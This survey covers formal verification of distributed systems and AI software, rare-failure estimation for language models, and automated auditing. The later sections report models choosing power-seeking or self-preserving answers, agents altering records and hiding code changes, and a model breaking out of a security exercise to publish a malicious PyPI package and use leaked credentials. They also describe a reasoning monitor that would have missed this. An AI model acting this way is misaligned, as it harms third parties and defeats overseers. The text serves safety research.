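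| Bug | Property violated | How the engineers found it |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes counted votes incorrectly while the group was changing | Safety | 48 hours of model checking on a 128-core machine |
| A leader could commit an earlier leader's entries too soon | Safety | Comparing the code with the specification |
| A leader could commit entries after a node had rejected them | Safety | Trace checking, then random runs of the specification |
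| A node could delete committed entries after an outdated message | Safety | Trace checking |
| A node could confirm entries that differed from the leader's | Safety | Trace checking for the previous bug |
| A node leaving the group could stop responding too early | Liveness | Random runs, after correcting the specification |

The voting bug stayed hidden in a working system. When the group changes from nodes A, B and C to C, D and E, a new leader needs a majority in each group, but CCF required only a majority of all five nodes. C, D and E could therefore elect one leader while A and B, which had not yet received the change, elected another. The bug did no harm because operators happened to add and remove nodes one at a time.

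Trace checking exposed the mismatch behind the bug in which a leader commits rejected entries. When a node rejected entries, the specification correctly left a certain counter unchanged, but the code could lower it. Searching the specification alone could not have found the bug, because the error was only in the code. The engineers changed one line of the specification to match the code, and random runs then produced a 34-state trace that violated one of the main safety properties. They turned the trace into a test, which confirmed that the real program had the bug.

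Existing tests had triggered the bug that deletes committed entries, but they passed because they did not check for it. Trace checking compares every recorded step with the specification, so it caught the bug.

Trace checking took about two months of one engineer's time, spread over four months, including work on TLC itself. Since one matching behaviour is enough for a trace to pass, the engineers added a depth-first search that stops at the first match. This reduced the time to check a trace against another, simpler specification from about an hour to less than a second.

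Howard and colleagues think MongoDB's attempt failed partly because its engineers did not let TLC fill in values missing from the log or combine several steps of the specification into one. Davis and colleagues had avoided filling in missing values for fear of hiding bugs, but in hindsight they thought it might have been worthwhile. CCF was also easier to check because its consensus protocol code has about 2,200 lines, compared with tens of thousands for MongoDB's replication. CCF's engineers were also willing to rewrite the specification until it matched the code. They now check traces automatically whenever someone changes the code.

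### Bugs in formally verified systems

IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar go further than trace checking. Their developers proved, with a machine checking each proof, that the server code itself meets its specification. For Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, these research systems were a chance to see what such proofs leave out. They read the code and tested it with network and disk faults, and found 16 bugs:

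| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |
| Tools used for verification | 3 |
| Specification | 2 |

Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code came from wrong assumptions about the outside world. Verdi's server treated each read from a network connection as a complete request, and crashed if only part of the request had arrived. Chapar's algorithm required a reliable network, but its servers used a network protocol that can lose and duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer value.

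IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once, so the proof did not rule out a repeated message incrementing a counter twice. Two of the bugs in the verification tools could make the tools accept an incorrect program.

The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the protocols themselves. Mature systems without proofs have many such bugs. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the result is still good evidence that the proofs worked for the parts they covered.

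The connecting code, specifications and tools that contained the bugs usually came to only a few hundred lines, so testing them thoroughly is practical. The researchers built tests for these parts that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Intel's engineers had dealt with the same weakness on the Core i7 by checking each proof's assumptions during simulation.

### Specifications written by language models

Writing a specification of existing code takes expert work, and every change to the code can make it outdated. Language models could do much of this work, but someone has to check that what they write describes the actual program. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, measure this on 11 real systems. The language model reads the code and writes a TLA+ specification, which receives four scores:

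- **Syntax:** whether the specification is valid TLA+.
- **Runtime:** the share of its actions that TLC can execute without errors.
- **Conformance:** the share of the program's actions that the specification reproduces when TLC compares it with traces of the real program.
- **Invariants:** the share of a prepared list of safety and liveness properties that hold.

In 2025, the best results for a simple lock and for the Raft code in the database etcd both came from Claude Sonnet 4, when it first translated the code statement by statement:

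| System | Lines of code | Syntax | Runtime | Conformance | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | 213 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| etcd's Raft | 2,159 | 100% | 67% | 15% | 92% |

The specification of etcd's Raft satisfied nearly all the required properties but matched little of what the program did, so an engineer who checked only the invariants would have learned almost nothing about etcd. Cheng and colleagues noticed that language models sometimes imitated well-known TLA+ specifications from their training data and left out details of the actual system. This would be a serious fault for a program like CCF, because several of its bugs were departures from standard Raft that a textbook specification would not contain.

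The language models in this test are from mid-2025, several generations ago, so current ones would probably score much higher. The tested models still wrote specifications that reproduced known bugs in five systems.

### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem published proofs about ordinary software that do not depend on a separate model of the program's design. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs apply to the instructions that the processor executes, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate them.

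The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzz test is a small program that passes random data to a library and watches for crashes. The researchers automatically turned these tests into specifications, replacing "does not crash on this input" with "does not crash on any input". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for each of 239 fuzz tests, the program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs.

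Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. Nobody has to read them, because a small program called a proof checker verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this makes proofs an ideal task for language models, because if a model invents a false step, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. This saves a lot of labour. Anthropic notes that people needed 20 person-years to verify the seL4 operating system kernel.

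Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. When Claude had to correct a library first, the proof applies to the corrected version.

The proofs have clear limits:

- They cover only the parts of each library that the fuzz tests use.
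- They rely on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, and the same library compiled for another kind of processor is a different program.
- A program that never crashes may still give wrong answers. For one piece of software, the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format, Claude also proved that the code follows the format's published specification.
- The test programs run a single thread, so the proofs do not rule out race conditions like the ones in DynamoDB's DNS system and ShardStore's index.

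### What engineers learn by writing specifications

Anthropic's researchers could derive their specifications automatically because "this program never crashes" means the same thing for every library. A protocol needs its own specification, and writing one often teaches engineers something. Howard and colleagues were surprised by how many bugs they first noticed while writing CCF's specification and comparing it with the code, before any tool had confirmed them. Brooker and Desai believe that writing a protocol formally gives deeper insight into it, which they give as one reason teams that use formal methods so often find ways to make their systems faster.

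If a language model writes the specification, the engineers may lose some of this insight. They would still see the counterexamples, but they would need to know the system well enough to spot an error in the specification, as Murat Demirbas did in ChatGPT's translation.

A specification derived from code can also copy the code's mistakes. The TLA+ specification of MongoDB's Realm reproduced the endless merge in the C++ code. TLC exposed it because a merge that never finishes is wrong under any specification. If the code had merged two changes consistently but in a way users did not want, the specification would have contained the same mistake and every generated test would have passed. When code and specification disagree, somebody also has to decide which is right. CCF's engineers often had to consult the original Raft paper and the system's developers to do this.

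None of these projects measured how much of the benefit came from writing the specification and how much from checking it. The effect of using AI to write specifications probably depends on what engineers would do without it. A team like CCF's, which was going to write a specification anyway, could miss bugs that its engineers would have noticed by writing it themselves. But most software has no formal specification, and DynamoDB's DNS system had none until after the outage. If AI makes engineers willing to model systems that look routine, they will gain some understanding they would otherwise have lacked.

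## Exhaustive checks on neural networks and AI agent software

Language models can help engineers check software, but AI systems need checking too. An AI agent consists of a language model and ordinary software that sends it text, reads its replies and carries out the actions specified in them, such as editing a file or sending an email. Engineers can search the states of this software much as they search the states of a protocol. The language model is a neural network, a large calculation whose numbers come from training rather than design, and checking it requires different methods.

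### A question about every input in a region

A neural network calculates output numbers from input numbers using values called parameters, which are fixed during training. A test runs this calculation on one input. Network verification checks whether the output meets some condition for every input in a region, such as every distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet. As with the Pentium's divider, the difficulty comes from the number of possible inputs rather than the order in which events can occur.

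A neuron, the basic unit of a network, computes a weighted sum of its inputs, *z*, and applies a simple function to it, commonly the ReLU function, max(0, *z*). A ReLU neuron is "active" if *z* is positive, in which case it outputs *z* unchanged, and "inactive" if *z* is negative, in which case it outputs 0. Both outputs are linear, so once a verifier assumes which neurons are active, the whole network is linear and a standard algorithm can find its largest output in the region.

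Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use a small network with one input *x*, two neurons and one output *y*:

*h₁* = max(0, *x*),  *h₂* = max(0, −*x*),  *y* = *h₁* + *h₂*.

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that *y* is at most 1 whenever *x* is between −1 and 1. Each neuron can be active or inactive, which gives four cases:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Possible *x* | *y* | Largest *y* |
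|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | *x* | 1 |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | −*x* | 1 |
| Active | Active | 0 only | 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 only | 0 | 0 |

The limit holds in every case, so it holds for every *x* in the range. If the range went up to 2 instead, the first case would give the counterexample *x* = 2.

Each extra neuron doubles the number of cases, so 300 neurons give 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so probably no algorithm is fast on every network. In practice, a verifier can often rule out many cases at once.

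One way is to calculate bounds. Each neuron in the example outputs at most 1, so *y* is at most 2, but this bound is too weak to prove the claim. Straight lines give a better one. When *x* is between −1 and 1, *h₁* is never above (*x* + 1)/2 and *h₂* is never above (1 − *x*)/2. Adding these cancels *x* and proves that *y* is at most 1, without splitting into cases. In larger networks the lines are often too loose, so the verifier splits into cases on one neuron and calculates tighter bounds for each case.

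### Collision avoidance for aircraft

Katz and colleagues tested their method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Engineers therefore trained 45 small networks, totaling less than 3 MB, to replace the table.

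Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice for inputs between the tested points.

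The Reluplex algorithm is designed to avoid splitting into cases. It temporarily allows a neuron's input and output to be inconsistent, repairs the inconsistency during the search, and splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. After it had split on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
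| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 hold, 4 ran out of time |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | 1 holds, 35 violated |
| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never advise "clear of conflict" | 42 each | All hold |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. One particular piece of advice throughout a region | 1 each | All hold |
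| 7. Large vertical separation: never advise a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": advise "weak left" again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

Reluplex settled 166 of these 171 questions. The violations it found were less dramatic than the bugs that TLC found at Amazon. The 35 violations of property 2 were acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the property was at fault. The violation of property 8 was a real disagreement with the original table, but simulations had already revealed it. Reluplex's 130 proofs were more useful, because no number of simulations could have replaced them. However, the program used rounded arithmetic, so even the proofs were not fully guaranteed.

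### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Researchers have held a yearly competition for neural network verification tools since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all of the ACAS Xu questions, which now number 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The property held in 139 questions and failed in 47. The questions included property 7, on which Reluplex had run out of time.

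The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses straight-line bounds and splitting, and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Two researchers built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

The largest network was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. The difficulty depends on the size of the region to search as well as the size of the network, and some of these properties let only one pixel of an image change, which keeps that region small.

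Language models are transformers, a more complicated kind of network. One set of problems in the competition, called ViT, used two transformers that classify images. The team that proposed them made them small enough to verify, with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The task was to prove that changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 never changes how the network classifies an image. The winner proved this for 123 of 200 images.

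A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but that result is hard to check. The organizers can refute a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample, and the team had already removed most images with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problems. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

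GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 1,200 times as many as VGGNet16 and over two million times as many as the ViT networks. The natural properties to check in a language model also involve far more inputs than small changes to one picture. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 pieces. Nobody is close to proving that a leading language model has a useful property for all possible prompts.

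### Rules that have no formula

A faster verifier would still need a property to check. Writing one is easy for ACAS Xu. Property 7 requires that neither strong turn ever has the lowest score, for any distance up to 60,760 feet, any pair of angles, and any speeds within fixed limits. It is easy to write because every term is a number that the network receives or produces. But the property covers only the network's advice. To prove that the advice prevents collisions, engineers would also need a model of how the aircraft move.

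The rule "do not deceive" has no agreed formula. Whether a sentence deceives someone depends on what is true, what the system has reason to treat as true, and what the reader will conclude. None of these is an input or output of the network. An engineer could choose a narrower rule, such as "if a user asks whether you are a robot, say so", but would have to define every way a user might ask.

One of the competition's benchmarks, safeNLP, attempts this. Its creators took sentences that ask a chatbot whether it is a robot and generated variations with changed letters, changed words or new phrasing. A language model turned each variation into a list of 30 numbers. For each original sentence, the creators then drew the smallest box containing the lists for its variations, and a verifier had to prove that a small classifier classifies every point in the box as this kind of question. They did the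 same with medical queries. Of the 1,080 boxes, 418 passed and 662 failed.

A pass proves the property for every point in the box, but someone may ask the question in words that fall outside it. A failure may occur at a point that corresponds to no sentence. A chatbot that recognizes the question may still answer it dishonestly.

Researchers who check agent software have run into the same problem. *S-Bus* (2026) describes software that coordinates language-model agents working on shared text. An early draft defined a race condition as leading outside every "valid goal trajectory". Reviewers objected that there is no agreed way to decide what text is valid, so the final definition covers only the order of reads and writes. The paper leaves whether the resulting text makes sense as a separate question for experiments.

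### Treating the language model as a part that may do anything

The software around a language model has states that engineers can list: which permissions a user has granted, which tool calls (requests to run another program) are waiting, how often a failed call has been retried, and which agent is changing which file. A model checker can check this software without a description of how the language model works. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an approach that treats the language model as a component with unpredictable output. If the checker tries every request the language model could make at every point, a successful check holds even when the language model is mistaken or someone has tricked it.

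Suppose an agent may delete a project folder only while it has a manager's approval. When the language model requests the deletion, the software looks up the approval and then deletes the folder. The manager can withdraw the approval at any time. A model checker would return this trace:

| Step | Event | Approval | Software | Folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | Given | Idle | Present |
| 1 | The language model requests the deletion | Given | Request received | Present |
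| 2 | The software checks the approval | Given | Ready to delete | Present |
| 3 | The manager withdraws the approval | Withdrawn | Ready to delete | Present |
| 4 | The software deletes the folder | Withdrawn | Finished | Deleted |

This is a check-then-act error, as in DynamoDB's DNS system. A manager may withdraw an approval after a proper deletion, so the rule "if the folder is gone, the approval stands" would flag correct behavior as an error. The engineer therefore adds a variable that records the approval's status at the moment of deletion, and requires that its value is never "withdrawn". If a withdrawal is final and the software stops after deleting the folder, the model has only nine reachable states.

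Checking the approval a second time narrows the gap between steps 2 and 4 but does not close it. The storage service has to check the approval and delete the folder in one step that nothing can interrupt.

The same model also shows why the software itself should check for approval. If the engineer instead wrote "check for approval first" in the language model's instructions and let the software carry out any deletion the language model requested, the checker would find a shorter trace, in which the manager withdraws the approval and the language model requests the deletion without checking.

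*Mind the Gap* (2025) studies such errors in agents and proposes merging the two tool calls into one, rewriting the user's request, and monitoring for risky pairs of calls. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports that on 66 tasks the three measures together cut the share of runs with such an error from 12% to 8%. The monitor used GPT-4o to identify risky pairs, so it could miss some. According to the same review, later work found this race in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between an agent's plan and its click.

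### Several agents at once

Agents that work in parallel can also lose one another's updates, like the two threads with the shared counter. *CoAgent* (2026) notes that programming tools such as Claude Code now run teams of agents that may change the same files, and that one product coordinates up to a hundred agents on a job. Ordinary locks prevent lost updates, but an agent may have to hold a lock for its entire task, blocking every other agent that needs the file.

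In *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 designed rules for how groups of three to seven agents should share locks and exchange messages. It wrote each design in PlusCal, which TLC then checked. Where an agent has a choice, such as approving a document or asking for changes, the design lists the options and TLC tries them all.

Of 48 designs, 18 failed at first. Deadlocks caused 20 of the 29 rounds of repair. In a typical deadlock, an agent whose tool call had failed sent an extra message, but the coordinating agent stopped after receiving the expected number, so the extra message was never read. Claude repaired each failing design using TLC's traces, and all 48 passed within four rounds. The largest had 7.7 million states, and no check took more than a minute.

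Xia and colleagues then ran 15 of the tasks with smaller language models, using both a design that had passed and one that had failed. Agents got stuck in 31.1% of runs with the failed designs and 14.1% with the verified designs, even though TLC had ruled out deadlock in the verified ones. The agents received the design as written instructions, and the software did not enforce the order of its steps. TLC had tried every option in the design, but the agents sometimes did something outside it. TLC also had not checked for agents that stay active without making progress.

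In a larger comparison, 4.5% of runs got stuck when a program handled every lock and message for the agents, compared with 8.8% when software only rejected messages and locks the design did not include. But agents under the stricter program completed all their objectives in 44.7% of runs, compared with 81.5% under the other software, because the program could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly.

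State explosion limits these checks too. The S-Bus researchers searched all 20,763,484 states of a model with three agents, but had to simplify it for four.

### Workflows and protocols

Some checks need no handwritten model. *Agentproof* (2026) extracts the graph of possible steps from agents built with four common programming frameworks, then checks it for dead ends and for paths that reach a sensitive action without human approval. The survey reports that 27% of 18 workflows had structural defects and 55% broke a rule requiring human approval, results that appear to be Agentproof's. The researchers picked the workflows themselves, so these percentages may not be typical. Agentproof does not try to prove that a language model's output is true.

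Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, used TLC to check five protocols that agents use to reach tools or other agents, including the widely used Model Context Protocol (MCP). They report 35 weaknesses in the specifications and confirmed 12 of them in working software. In one trace, a program opens and closes an MCP session, but the credential it used stays valid. No attacker is involved, and MCP's specification does not require the credential to be cancelled.

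Many of the 35 are therefore gaps relative to the researchers' own list of desirable properties, and a careful reader of the specifications might have noticed some of them. Failures that arise from combining protocols are harder to find by reading. When Zheng and colleagues modelled pairs of connections, 30 of 43 security properties failed. For example, text fetched from an untrusted web page through one connection could lead an agent to misuse another, even though both connections worked as intended. The search covered only pairs and at most 12 operations, so the properties that passed could still fail in larger combinations or longer runs.

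Theorem proving avoids such limits on length. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Lean proof assistant to verify that the steps of an agent's workflow fit together. The proofs depend on explicit assumptions about each step, which a language model may not meet.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers want proofs about what an AI system does to the world, not just about its software. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose combining a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the AI system safe according to both. They argue that, above some level of risk, AI developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe, just as critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards.

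In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that developers would still have to convince everyone that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they worked directly on listing the threats that worry them. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson expects no strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term, partly because physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to complete sets of symbolic rules.

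A reader's comment on Dickson's post replies that physicists do have a complete account of the laws behind everyday matter. This is a weak answer because knowing the laws is not enough to calculate their consequences. An exact description of 300 interacting quantum particles with two states each can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, the same as the number of cases for an ACAS Xu network. Nobody could use a model like that to predict how a cell will behave, let alone how a person will react to an email.

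The same comment argues more convincingly that engineers can design systems that can be verified. A world model then has to include everything that might happen, but it doesn't have to be exact. Amazon's engineers, for example, let a server crash at any step in their models instead of predicting when it would crash. In the same way, an engineer can prove that an agent's software never pays out more than a fixed sum, no matter what the language model requests or what anyone writes to it.

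Exhaustive checking works less well when harm depends on how people respond. If the formal model lets readers react to advice in any way, it will include harmful reactions to any useful advice, so no system that gives useful advice will pass the check. To rule out those reactions, the engineer needs evidence about how people react, and the proof is only as reliable as that evidence.

Another co-author of the 2024 paper, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, compares the objections to an older dispute over whether proving programs correct was worthwhile, and blames the sceptics' attitude for decades of disastrous consequences. The comparison helps the case for verifying software, and Claude's proofs for 123 libraries have since weakened the old complaint that such proofs take too much labour. But those proofs needed a model of a processor and an operating system,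 both of which engineers had designed and documented. Hatfield-Dodds's objection concerns parts of the world that nobody designed, so the proofs do not answer it.

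## Searching for rare failures in language models

Nobody can yet prove that a leading language model will behave properly on every prompt. Developers instead test it on a sample of prompts and try to infer how often it will fail in use. The worst failures may be so rare that no test set of practical size contains one, so researchers have looked for ways to find or measure them without relying on chance.

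### What a clean set of tests establishes

Suppose a language model fails with probability *p* on each use. The chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ and drops to 5% when *np* is about 3. If *n* tests produce no failures, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

With 10,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, or up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true number could be zero, but 10,000 tests are too few to establish that. The tester would need three billion clean tests to lower the limit to one failure in a billion uses.

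The bound also assumes that the tests are a random sample of what users will do. Suppose one kind of prompt always causes a failure and makes up one in a million test prompts. A set of 10,000 tests then has a 99% chance of missing it. If that kind of prompt later spreads online and makes up one in a thousand real requests, a billion uses will include a million failures, more than three times the bound. The calculation was correct only for the mix of prompts in the tests. IBM raised a similar objection about the Pentium, that people do not divide random numbers.

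Repeating the same prompts can also add less information than testing different ones. Running 100 prompts 100 times each gives 10,000 results but covers only 100 prompts. If the person or program grading the answers misses half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles.

### Forecasting from near misses

A test that records only "pass" or "fail" loses information, because some passes are much closer to failure than others. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a prompt it refuses once may succeed on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that a given query produces a given behaviour. They measure it for each query in a small test and use the highest values to predict what will happen across far more queries.

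Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log *Q*(*n*) shrinks roughly as a power of *n*, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides it by about the same factor. If that factor were 2, the figures might look like this:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability expected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
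| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A tester who ran each of 1,000 such queries once would almost certainly see no failures. The tester would still learn from the forecast that 100,000 queries probably include one that causes a failure about one time in ten.

To make a forecast, the researchers convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which should rise in a straight line with log *n*. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the small test and extend it. Extreme value theory, the statistics of records such as the highest flood in a century, gives reasons to expect a straight line but doesn't guarantee one.

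In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which they could read directly from the language model's output probabilities.

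The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a language model look safer than it is.

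An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is surprisingly large if 72% of the forecasts have an error below 1. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must be off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The forecasts are therefore often good but sometimes very bad, and a developer has no obvious way to tell which are which.

Jones and colleagues also tried the method on 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a language model to a job such as sales or medicine. They forecast how many prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to pick the power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question, using only tests in which no prompt had led it to do so. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the bell curve.

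A harmful answer that is unlikely on any single query can become likely over many queries. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing it, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

The forecasts extend at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Forecasting from 10,000 tests to a billion uses would require extending them by five, and the result would be impractical to check. Jones and colleagues also drew the small and large sets from the same source, so the method does not account for changes in what users ask. They suggest repeating the forecast with real queries while the system is in use, which would help if the change is gradual.

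### Estimating one chance in a billion

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a narrower problem whose answers they could check exactly. Given a formal description of the possible prompts, they estimated how often a small language model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) would be one particular token. They chose target tokens that came up between once in 100,000 and once in a billion prompts.

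To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each language model on about 4.3 billion (2³²) random prompts. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 (2¹⁶) prompts. Even 4.3 billion prompts contain only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event, so the "true" values for the rarest tokens are rough estimates.

One approach is importance sampling, which makes rare prompts common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model produces a token only if the prompt contains two particular words, and each word independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing. The token then appears once in a million prompts. If a researcher instead generates prompts in which each word appears half the time, a quarter of them produce the token. Each of these prompts is (1/1,000 ÷ 1/2)² = 4 millionths as likely in the original mix as in the new one. A quarter of 4 millionths is the true rate of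 1 in a million, and a few dozen prompts are enough to estimate it.

The researcher does not know in advance which words matter, so Wu and Hilton used the network's gradients to estimate how much each possible change to the prompt would raise the target token's score. One of their methods adjusts the odds of each word separately. Another takes a random walk through whole prompts, so it can also find combinations of words.

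The other approach, activation extrapolation, works without finding a prompt that produces the token. It records the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) for ordinary prompts, then estimates how often unusual combinations of them should occur. Wu and Hilton's best version splits the last layer's activations into two parts and assumes they vary independently. It can then pair any first part with any second, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

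Importance sampling worked best, and both approaches beat ordinary random sampling. Adjusting words separately worked better on the smaller networks, and the random walk worked better on the larger ones, where combinations of words probably matter more. But all the networks were tiny, with one, two or four layers. The prompts were also strings of independently drawn tokens, so most made no sense.

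Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling can fail completely when triggering prompts are hard to find. They give the example of a program that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output is obviously about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

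The ranking also depends on how one scores the estimates. With *r* for the true probability divided by the estimate, Wu and Hilton's penalty is

*r* − ln *r* − 1.

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often returned because it had found no example. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula whose constants they fitted to the true probabilities. A developer could not do this for a real system, because the true probabilities are what the developer is trying to estimate.

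*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces this penalty with one that stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. The paper also introduces a method that breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. If one sample in ten gets past each of nine stages, the whole event has a probability of one in a billion, but measuring each stage takes only hundreds or thousands of samples. At each stage, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, copies them, and varies the copies slightly.

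When underestimates and overestimates are about equally bad, the new method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer networks and nearly tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates are much worse, Wu and Hilton's activation method could still do better, because its errors tend to be overestimates. Parulekar and Liu also worked with small networks and single tokens. No one has shown that these methods work for the failures developers worry about, which involve long answers or many actions in a row.

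### One language model auditing another

Automated auditing looks for situations in which a language model misbehaves, without trying to estimate how common they are. The parts of the auditor that Anthropic describes in its 2025 risk report are typical: seed instructions, a prompt for the auditor, a prompt for a judge, and the transcripts that result. The process goes roughly like this:

1. A person writes a seed instruction, for example "put the target in charge of a company's accounts and let it discover a fraud."
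2. The auditor, a language model, turns this into a scenario. It writes the messages the target will receive and makes up the results of any tools the target uses.
3. The target responds, and the auditor continues the scenario in whatever direction looks most likely to cause trouble.
4. Another language model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for various kinds of misbehaviour.
5. People read the transcripts with the worst scores.

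Researchers can build scenarios that reveal very specific failures. In summer 2026, Anthropic published cases in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person who was acting for them. Developers can then measure how often similar failures happen and build safeguards against them.

Audits can also miss serious failures. In September 2026 Anthropic analysed four incidents in which its language models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises that asked them to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used a password or key leaked by one of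 them to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of anything this serious. Anthropic had never tested the model on a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its proper limits. An auditor can explore only the kinds of situation that its seeds or its own output lead it to, much as TLC can explore only the kinds of failure an engineer has included in the specification. The judge can also be wrong. A monitor Anthropic tried, which read the language model's reasoning, would have missed the PyPI incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

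Anthropic has since added such exercises to its tests. In a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is unsure how worrying the 30% is, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Some of these failures may therefore be false alarms.

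Even an accurate judge produces many false alarms when real failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches every real failure but wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts, and one transcript in 10,000 contains a real failure. Among 100,000 transcripts, it will flag about 10 that contain real failures and 1,000 that are harmless. A person can read 1,010 transcripts, but not the millions that a larger search would flag.

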